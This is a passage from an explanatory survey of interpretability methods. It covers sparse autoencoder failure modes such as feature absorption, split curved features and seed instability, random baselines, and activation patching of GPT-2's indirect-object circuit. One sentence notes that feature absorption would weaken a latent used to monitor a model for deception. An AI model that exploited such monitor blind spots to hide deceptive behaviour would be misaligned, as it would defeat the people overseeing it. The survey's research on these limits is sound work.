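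The projection affects the shape of a latent's receptive field, the region of activation space where the latent is active. A ReLU latent is active wherever a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU shifts the boundary but keeps it flat. A TopK latent is active where fewer than k other latents have higher values, and its receptive field is made up of wedges. TopK therefore works best for concepts that lie in different directions from the origin.

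A ReLU latent is active on only one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts lie at the points 1, 2 and 3 on a line, any latent that is active at 2 is also active at 1 or at 3, so the middle concept can't have a latent to itself. Two latents, one active above 1.5 and the other above 2.5, could still identify all three concepts together. But a researcher who looked at these latents one by one would name them "2 or more" and "3 or more", and would have no name for "2" alone.

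Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in two dimensions, where each cluster stood for a concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never above 0.5 for a cluster closer to the origin that no straight line could separate. TopK latents did rather poorly on both.

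TopK also has trouble when some concepts vary in more ways than others. In another test, five clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of latents, k, for each cluster, and its error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

The researchers then designed an SAE for both situations. In SpaDE (sparsemax distance encoder), each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a point in activation space, and the encoder computes

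z = sparsemax(−s‖x − wᵢ‖²)

where s is a scaling factor and sparsemax is the projection onto lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 on the line and s = 1, the activation 2 gives (0, 1, 0), and 2.5 gives (0, 0.5, 0.5). The middle concept now has its own latent, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first test. In the second, with suitable settings, the number of active latents almost matched the number of dimensions.

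The differences also appeared in trained networks. Hindupur and colleagues trained small transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar and looked for latents that matched parts of speech. SpaDE's best latents scored a perfect 1. ReLU's and JumpReLU's scored lower, and the sparsity that gave the best score differed between parts of speech. On DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the most specific latents for all ten kinds of image tested, with perfect scores for a few, including French horns and tench, a kind of fish.

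These tests favour SpaDE somewhat. Its designers had the two tested properties in mind, and they used only concepts that exclude each other. Such concepts suit an encoder whose latents compete to be closest, but many features of a text occur together. The researchers don't claim that SpaDE is the best SAE for every purpose, and they note that it relies on concepts being far apart.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) overstate what the other SAEs miss. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, an article about the same work, they write that a latent "will never activate" for a concept whose shape doesn't suit the encoder. In their own experiment, ReLU latents did activate for the cluster near the origin, but they also activated for its neighbours, so the concept was detectable but had no latent of its own.

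### When a specific latent takes over from a general one

An SAE can also misrepresent features that its encoder could separate. *A is for Absorption* first showed an SAE recovering four artificial features, then tested a case where one feature occurred only when another was present.

Suppose that A and B are perpendicular features of strength 1 and that B never occurs without A. As before, a combined entry along A + B lets the autoencoder represent an input containing both features with one latent instead of two. The sum of the latents also falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41, so the combined entry reduces either penalty. The earlier two-dimensional example needed a larger dictionary to fit this entry, but here it can replace the entry for B, because B never has to be reconstructed alone. The latent for A is again inactive whenever B is present. This happened in the experiment, and the researchers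 call it feature absorption.

They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, using latents that tracked the first letter of a word. One latent appeared to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's entry had about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", but the latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

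This contribution affected the model's output. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to give the word's first letter. Doing so had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent's entry.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. It was more frequent in sparser SAEs and in those with more latents. The reported count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent is still weakly active.

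A researcher who looked only at what activates the main latent would find that the name "starts with S" fits nearly every example. The exceptions are words that start with S but don't activate the latent. To find them, a researcher has to suspect what the latent is for and collect examples independently of its activations. Here the probe, which uses labels, exposed the fault in the sparse autoencoder, which doesn't. The same fault would be more serious in a latent used to monitor a model for deception.

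### Days of the week

Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude can be split because they are roughly independent, and breeds of dog can be split because a dog has only one breed. Days of the week, which are arranged in order around a circle, can't be split either way.

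Sparsity encourages an SAE to break up a circle, such as one representing the days of the week, into separate latents. Suppose the days are seven evenly spaced points on a circle around the origin, with one day on the horizontal axis. Four dictionary entries, pointing right, up, left and down, can rebuild every day, but six of the seven days need two entries. With seven entries, one for each day, every day needs only one. The second dictionary is sparser, and a researcher could easily name its latents "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, but no single latent shows that Monday comes between Sunday and Tuesday.

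Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In the rebuilt activations, days and months formed circles in the right order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that these models use the circles for calculations with days and months.

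Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied curved concepts more generally. They distinguish three outcomes:

- In capture, a small, fixed group of latents represents the whole curve.
- In shattering, each latent covers a separate piece.
- In dilution, many latents cover overlapping pieces.

On artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes, capture occurred only when the number of latents that could be active at once was in a middle range. The researchers then trained five kinds of SAE on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found mostly dilution. When representing years, for example, some latents responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, and others responded to the decade.

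As a result, the names of latents can be misleading. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of this work by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of temperature in the same model. A latent named "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and another, about extreme heat and its effects, is active at the other. Both names are accurate, but someone reading them separately could easily conclude that the model has two weather features and not notice that it has a temperature scale.

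Curved features may also use up latents that other features need. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes conditions under which a few common curved features would attract a huge share of the latents, but leaves open whether real networks meet them. *The Geometric Wall* (2026), which covers 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, reports that the dimension and curvature of a layer's activations help predict how much an SAE there gains from extra latents.

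For days of the week, though, seven separate latents may describe the model better than they seem to. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between two days on the circle represent anything. They moved activations around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Earlier researchers had seen smooth changes, but they had intervened close to the output.

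The positions between days don't seem to represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "early" and "late" shift a day towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues found these shifts too, but they were small, and phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. When the model completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move off the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than into the gap between them.

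The days of the week are discrete, so an SAE with a latent for each day has found all seven and missed only their arrangement. This may not hold for continuous features such as temperature or colour. A circular arrangement also doesn't prove that a model calculates with the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who describe cyclic concepts that form a circle even though the model doesn't use it for the calculation.

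### One token or a whole turn

An SAE encodes each token's activation separately, and its loss is summed over tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that minimising this loss is equivalent to finding the most probable latents when each token's latents have a prior probability proportional to exp(−λR(z)), where λR(z) is the sparsity penalty. The prior for a whole text is the product of these priors, so it treats latents at different positions as independent, and the expected number of active latents is the same at the start of a text as at the end.

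Language models' activations don't fit these assumptions. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations vary along more dimensions later in a text, and that the previous 500 tokens account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. The prior allows a latent to stay active throughout a passage, but the loss doesn't reward this.

Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to ordinary SAEs, splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a remainder, and requires only the remainder to be sparse. On Gemma-2-2B, it reconstructed activations about as accurately as ordinary SAEs. On stories, the predicted part was similar for tokens within the same event and different across events. The SAEs' latents mostly grouped tokens by word, so they grouped "and" in one scene with "and" in another.

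The predicted part is a weighted average of material from earlier tokens, so it would change slowly in almost any text. The results on sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, are more informative. In these sentences, the predicted part linked the words according to the correct reading, while SAE latents linked them according to the misleading one.

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) changed only the SAE's input. They averaged the activations of all the tokens in each conversation turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and trained an SAE on the averages. The practical motive, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), is that even a short transcript can produce thousands of active latents, many of which respond only to syntax or particular tokens.

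Averaging over the tokens in a turn favours features that stay active across many of them. In a turn of 200 tokens, a word-level feature of strength 10 on a single token contributes 0.05 to the average, while a feature of strength 1 on every token contributes 1, which is twenty times as much.

Der and colleagues ran chatbot conversations through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, trained both kinds of SAE on its activations, and compared the SAEs on held-out turns. In one of these turns, the assistant said that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The descriptions of the ordinary SAE's most active latents were about digits and arithmetic. The descriptions for the turn-averaged SAE included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". That latent may detect mistakes, but a latent that detects only the puzzles would get the same description if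 the assistants in these conversations usually answer them incorrectly. Running the same puzzle with a correct answer would help distinguish the two possibilities.

The researchers also had a language model judge the descriptions on 2,000 turns. The judge picked the right turn from ten candidates 95.0% of the time when given descriptions from an ordinary SAE, ranked by each latent's highest activation, compared with 73.9% for the turn-averaged SAE. But when asked which list described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged SAE's list 79.7% of the time. Some of this difference may come from the labelling. The language model that wrote the descriptions was shown whole turns for the turn-averaged SAE and highlighted tokens for the ordinary one, which would encourage broader descriptions for the turn-averaged SAE.

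### How free is the discovery?

Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who works on competing causal methods, argued in 2026 that researchers' expectations influence which features an SAE finds. In his account, researchers start with intuitions about what an SAE should find, and if it finds something else, they adjust the setup and train again. He argues that after enough rounds they have optimised for the result they expected, which he considers an informal kind of supervised learning. Potts was disputing what researchers often present as the main advantage of SAEs, that training without labels should allow them to find features nobody thought of.

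The choice of training data is another source of supervision. Potts cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs trained on data from a particular task do better on evaluations of that task than general-purpose ones. Training data can also affect the vocabulary, as in the turn-averaged SAE, which was trained only on conversations with an assistant. When Der and colleagues gave it a computer graphics paper, one active latent was described as "Video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations". A financial document activated a latent for investment advice "responses".

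Potts also points out that an SAE has a fixed number of latents, while the number of possible concepts may be infinite. If a concept is missing from the SAE, the network may still represent it, and the only way to check with SAEs is to change something and retrain. He estimates that reproducing Gemma Scope would cost over $200,000 in training compute alone. He thinks training thousands or even millions of small supervised models can be cheaper than training one large SAE.

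Adjusting the settings is still much weaker supervision than labelling. A researcher who trains 64 SAEs and keeps the one with the most convincing latents provides six bits of information, whereas 10,000 yes-or-no labels can provide a probe with up to 10,000 bits. The choice of data can provide far more information than the choice of settings, but even a researcher who picks the texts doesn't specify which tokens should activate which latent.

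SAEs have also led researchers to features they weren't looking for. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model to an SAE's latents on Llama-3.1-8B to find which tended to be active together and which tended to exclude each other, then grouped the latents accordingly. Some groups corresponded to curves the researchers already knew about, including temperature, colour and political bias. Another revealed a curve they hadn't identified before, for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

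Expectations also played some part in this. The researchers had compared ways of grouping latents on three known concepts (colours, days and temperature). Grouping by direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the three, while grouping by joint activity worked. But none of these concepts has much to do with measurement error, so the comparison can't have biased the method towards finding it. Bhalla and colleagues present the finding as a hypothesis. Now that the concept has a name, other researchers can test the hypothesis by writing passages with different amounts of measurement error and training a probe.

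## Why do two dictionaries trained on the same model disagree?

Two SAEs can learn different features even when they are trained on the same layer of the same model with the same method. Researchers have studied two causes: the size of the dictionary and the random seed, a number that determines the latents' starting values before training.

### What a larger dictionary adds

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent in a smaller one. In the smaller SAE, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger SAE, three latents covered the same material: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

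In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries only subdivide smaller ones, which would let researchers treat a small SAE as a summary of a large one. They call a list of features "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features breaks down into simpler parts).

Their first method, SAE stitching, moves latents from one SAE to another. This is possible because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term for each active latent. Suppose the activations contain a vector f whenever a certain phrase occurs. If the small SAE misses f, adding the large SAE's latent for it removes the error. If the small SAE already reconstructs f, the sum contains 2f and the error goes up. The change in error therefore shows whether the latent adds information that the small SAE lacks.

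Leask and colleagues applied this to eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. There were too many combinations to test, so they classified latents by direction. They called a latent novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma, and called the rest reconstruction latents.

Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768. One of these unmatched latents responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Both SAEs had larger reconstruction errors where this latent was active, but the increase was twice as large for the smaller SAE (0.59 against 0.29). Adding unmatched latents to a smaller SAE reduced its error on average, so the smaller SAE had missed some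 information altogether.

A reconstruction latent from the larger SAE has to replace similar latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues linked latents from the two SAEs whose cosine similarity was above the threshold, then swapped each linked group as a whole. They moved in stages from 768 latents to 12,288, alternating between adding novel latents and swapping groups, and the error fell on average at every stage. The swaps also reduced the number of active latents, because the larger SAE represented the same information more sparsely.

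Some of the larger SAE's latents were each close to several latents in the smaller one, which is the opposite of splitting. Leask and colleagues think these latents are combinations, which sparsity favours for the same reason it favours a single latent for "red triangle".

The cosine threshold can misclassify these combinations. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it narrowly qualifies as a reconstruction latent. An equal mixture of three has a cosine of only 0.58 with each and counts as novel, even if the small SAE already has all three parts. Measuring the error directly would reveal the mistake, because adding the mixture to the small SAE would count every part twice and increase the error.

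### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues' second method uses a meta-SAE to test whether latents are atomic. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the dictionary entries of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. They trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 entries of a GPT-2 SAE, and it used about four meta-latents to represent each entry.

The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The entry for rugby used meta-latents for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. The entry for the Android operating system used meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

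To check these results, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong candidates were random latents. Choosing between latents for Einstein and another German physicist would have better tested how much of a latent its parts capture.

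The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary entries. Its meta-latents therefore miss nearly half of what distinguishes one entry from another, and some of what is missing may be specific to Einstein. The meta-latents may not be atomic either. They depend on the meta-SAE's size and sparsity setting, so a meta-latent for "famous people" could also be a combination.

The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, performance dropped only slightly. This is good evidence that large dictionaries partly recombine what small ones contain. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical list of features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

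In January 2024, Anthropic's researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they kept finding interpretable features but had found no clear evidence that these were the "true features". They left open whether features are just a useful abstraction.

### Changing only the seed

The effect of the seed is more surprising, because a researcher has no reason to prefer one seed to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. Only about 30% of latents were shared between seeds for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

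These percentages depend on how researchers match latents. An SAE's latents have no meaningful order, so latent 12 in one SAE doesn't correspond to latent 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

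One could instead match each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE. If latents P and Q in one SAE have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with latent R in the other, and neither is close to anything else, both have a match under this method, but only P does under one-to-one pairing. The difference rarely matters in practice, and Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share of matches either way.

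The threshold of 0.7 is fairly generous. Two vectors with this cosine are 46 degrees apart, and projecting one onto the other preserves only about half of its squared length. A stricter threshold would lower the shared percentage. But 0.7 is still far above chance. In a space with 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.16 with a given vector. Paulo and Belrose defend their choice by pointing out that the cosines form two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor ones.

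Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia 160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these latents had low-scoring descriptions, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in a second SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to it and a vague description about characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have listed these legal abbreviations among the model's features.

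Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't give a universal list of the features a model uses. They also warn about comparing published SAEs. All the SAEs in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similarities between them may be partly due to it.

### Can researchers make the results more consistent?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this conclusion is too pessimistic, and that researchers should routinely measure consistency and choose training methods that improve it. If the same latents appear in every run, researchers can reuse their descriptions and have a firmer basis for studying how features interact.

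Their measure also uses the best one-to-one pairing, but it averages the cosines instead of counting how many exceed a threshold:

consistency = (1/n) × the sum of |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)| over the n pairs

Here aᵢ is an entry in one dictionary and bᵢ is its partner in the other. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents scored 0.80. Song and colleagues compared learned entries with the true ones in a small artificial test with 16 known features, where TopK scored 0.97 and a standard ReLU SAE scored 0.63. They also give mathematical conditions under which the answer is unique.

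The score of 0.80 is an average, so it is not directly comparable with "42% shared". If 70% of pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest had 0.38, the average would be 0.80 even though three in ten latents had no close counterpart. Still, Song and colleagues' SAEs seem to have been more consistent, since 83% of their pairs had cosines above 0.58. Song and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and a different part of the model, and they picked the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

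Common latents were more consistent than rare ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 for the few most frequent latents and 0.51 for the rarest. Closely matched latents also had more similar descriptions. When a language model rated the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10, closely matched pairs averaged 8.3 and the worst-matched pairs 1.7.

Another of their experiments shows that two dictionaries can disagree even when both are nearly complete. They gave SAEs 160 latents to represent 80 artificial features. Each SAE recovered the features well, scoring 0.95 against the true dictionary, but two SAEs scored only 0.77 against each other. With twice as many latents as features, each run had spare latents and used them differently.

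On one point the two groups contradict each other. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than ReLU, while Song and colleagues found it more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, have the most data on this. In their main experiment they trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, then counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) for each latent. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. This table compares SAEs with similar numbers of active latents:

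| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose, but ReLU's stability comes with less accurate reconstruction. Many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were almost never active, which lowered their average, so the ranking may depend on how well each type of SAE was tuned.

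Larger dictionaries don't always overlap less, although Paulo and Belrose found that they did. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 21.9% to 8.8% in an early layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M.

### What the unstable latents have in common

Unstable latents tend to be less useful, which makes instability somewhat less of a concern. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents from the reconstruction did much less damage than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower frequency.

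Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones tended to respond to phrases and meanings, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. Given only a latent's description, GPT-5 could identify its group 88% of the time.

More training reduced the share of unstable latents at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that these latents represent real structure that SAEs can divide up in several ways. The unstable latents from different runs pointed in different directions, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, which had fewer dimensions than the region covered by stable latents.

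They reproduced this with artificial data. In a 32-dimensional space, they gave 80 features unrelated directions and squeezed another 20 into a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found roughly the same plane. The experiment shows that crowding is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in language models.

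Concepts that a model represents as curves, such as temperature, could also make two dictionaries disagree. Bhalla and colleagues compare the latents that cover a curve to neurons in the brain that each respond to a different range of values. Nothing determines where one range ends and the next begins, so one SAE might have a latent for 5–15 °C while another has one for 10–20 °C. Both SAEs would have found temperature, but a researcher matching their latents one by one would find many differences.

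Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and was more stable. Some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during this training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

### Random baselines

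A good description doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described a sample of latents, and each description was scored by how well a language model could use it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. In many settings, especially with larger models, descriptions of latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

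In a control where every token got a new random vector each time it occurred, scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the random networks scored well because they preserve structure already in the text. A network with random weights still starts from the same vector whenever it reads "lion", so an SAE can learn an easily described latent for that word.

Heap and colleagues looked for a difference that the scores didn't show by measuring how many different tokens activated each latent. In the random networks, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens, regardless of layer. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. They claim only that high description scores don't prove that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones, not that SAEs learn nothing more.

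Comparing seeds is a better test here than scoring descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, even though descriptions of latents could still score well.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact but restricted the SAE. In one baseline, the dictionary entries stayed at their random starting values, and in another, the encoder stayed at its own. In a third, the entries could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

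The third baseline nearly matched ordinary SAEs, scoring 0.87 against their 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others. But its entries were not really random, because a vector that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn until their cosine is 0.6 and still satisfy the rule. This left the SAE room to learn a great deal.

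The fully frozen baselines are therefore more informative, and their results were mixed. An SAE with a frozen dictionary explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7. But in one comparison, an SAE with a frozen dictionary detected concepts as accurately as an ordinary SAE (0.70 for both). With 73,728 latents to choose from, a researcher can probably find one that happens to track a given concept.

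Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of SAE on 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction alone would not have distinguished them. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

### Giraffes and fat giraffes

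Even perfect agreement between SAEs wouldn't show that a network computes with the features they find, because they could all be wrong in the same way. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, illustrated this with an imaginary network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers use these numbers to draw the animal.

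The second half of this network has no variable for "giraffe", but an SAE trained on its activations would probably learn a latent for it. Almost all fifty attributes matter for every drawing, so describing a giraffe with them takes many active latents, while a "giraffe" latent can do it alone. A larger dictionary could add a latent for "fat giraffe". These names would fit the inputs, and SAEs trained with different seeds might well learn the same latents.

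The two descriptions lead to different predictions about new cases. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the network would draw a unicorn, even if its training data included none. A researcher could predict this from the attributes but not from a list of animals.

Chughtai and Bushnaq later generalised the argument in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in the data passing through a layer, from features of the model, which later computations use. In one of their examples, ten neurons together approximate the function x². Only one direction in their ten-dimensional space affects the next layer, but the activations alone don't reveal which. Chughtai and Bushnaq recommend using information about the rest of the network, such as its weights or the activations in other layers, when choosing features.

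One reply is that a language model, unlike a model that only draws animals, handles thousands of tasks, from Latin grammar to computer code. Only a few of them come up in any one text. An SAE has to fit all of them into a limited dictionary. It may not have room for a thousand animals, in which case fifty attributes could be a better use of the space. This makes the argument less damaging for language models, but it also means that the features an SAE learns depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

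Other researchers accept that SAEs may report giraffes and defend the result as case analysis. Software testers often divide a program's inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then test each group. Latents could provide such groups for a neural network. If the network behaves the same way for all requests involving fat giraffes, a researcher can check a few of them instead of all of them. Some knowledge may also consist of separate cases. For example, a model can't work out celebrities' birthdays from a general rule.

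A researcher who uses this defence gives up the claim that the network itself computes with the groups. The researcher also has more to check, because a latent's name doesn't guarantee that the network treats everything under that name alike. These checks cover only the groups the SAE found, so the researcher would get no warning about the unicorn.

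## What does causal patching add, and what does it presuppose?

Activation patching can test whether a network uses the patterns that probes and sparse autoencoders find in its activations. The researcher still has to choose two inputs to compare, a part of the network to change, and a way to score the result.

### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure with an example about landmarks:

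1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the stored one from the clean run.

If the patched run produces "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher then patches each of the remaining components of interest in turn.

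Most patches only move the output part of the way, so the researcher needs a metric. A common one uses logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. If LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect of a patch is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

This is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run, the effect is 0.25, although the model still answers "Rome".

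### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known application of patching is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small predicts the indirect object of a sentence. For example, the right answer to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Across many such prompts, the model preferred the right name to the other one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit, a part of the network mainly responsible for one task, which contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. At each position, a head gives weights to the tokens so far and copies information from those with high weights.

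The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as straight to the logits without passing through other heads. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Patching three of the heads greatly reduced the model's preference for "Mary".

This showed that the three heads mattered but not what to call them. Wang and colleagues then found that "Mary" received 0.59 of the heads' attention on average. They guessed that the heads copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five resulting tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They named the three heads "name mover heads".

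They had different grounds for each of the other names:

| Class of head | Grounds for the name |
|---|---|
| Name mover | Attention to names, and the copying test |
| Negative name mover | The same test with the sign reversed |
| S-inhibition | Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to "John", the subject (S) |
| Duplicate token | Attention from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction, previous token | Resemblance to two kinds of head known from earlier research |
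| Backup name mover | Behaviour after the researchers had disabled the name movers |

Some of these names fit less well than others. Induction heads are named for continuing repeated sequences. If "John" followed by "Smith" appears early in a text, they make "Smith" more likely after the next "John". In this circuit, however, later heads use their output to locate the first "John". The name "backup name movers" fits even less well. Disabling all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5% because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues gave the name to the eight most influential of these heads. Only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers before the name movers were disabled. One had seemed to copy the subjects of clauses, and a researcher studying it in the intact model would probably have named it for that.

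The overall account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model answers by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without the insertion. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

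The circuit is incomplete. On its own it achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference, but Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. They also intervened only on attention heads while tracing the circuit, so it could contain nothing else. When they disabled every perceptron after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, yet no perceptron is named in the circuit.

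The names are now standard. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's name mover and S-inhibition heads but credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. An AI agent that reports name movers in GPT-2 may therefore be recalling them from training rather than finding them in the model.

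### How the setup changes the list of components

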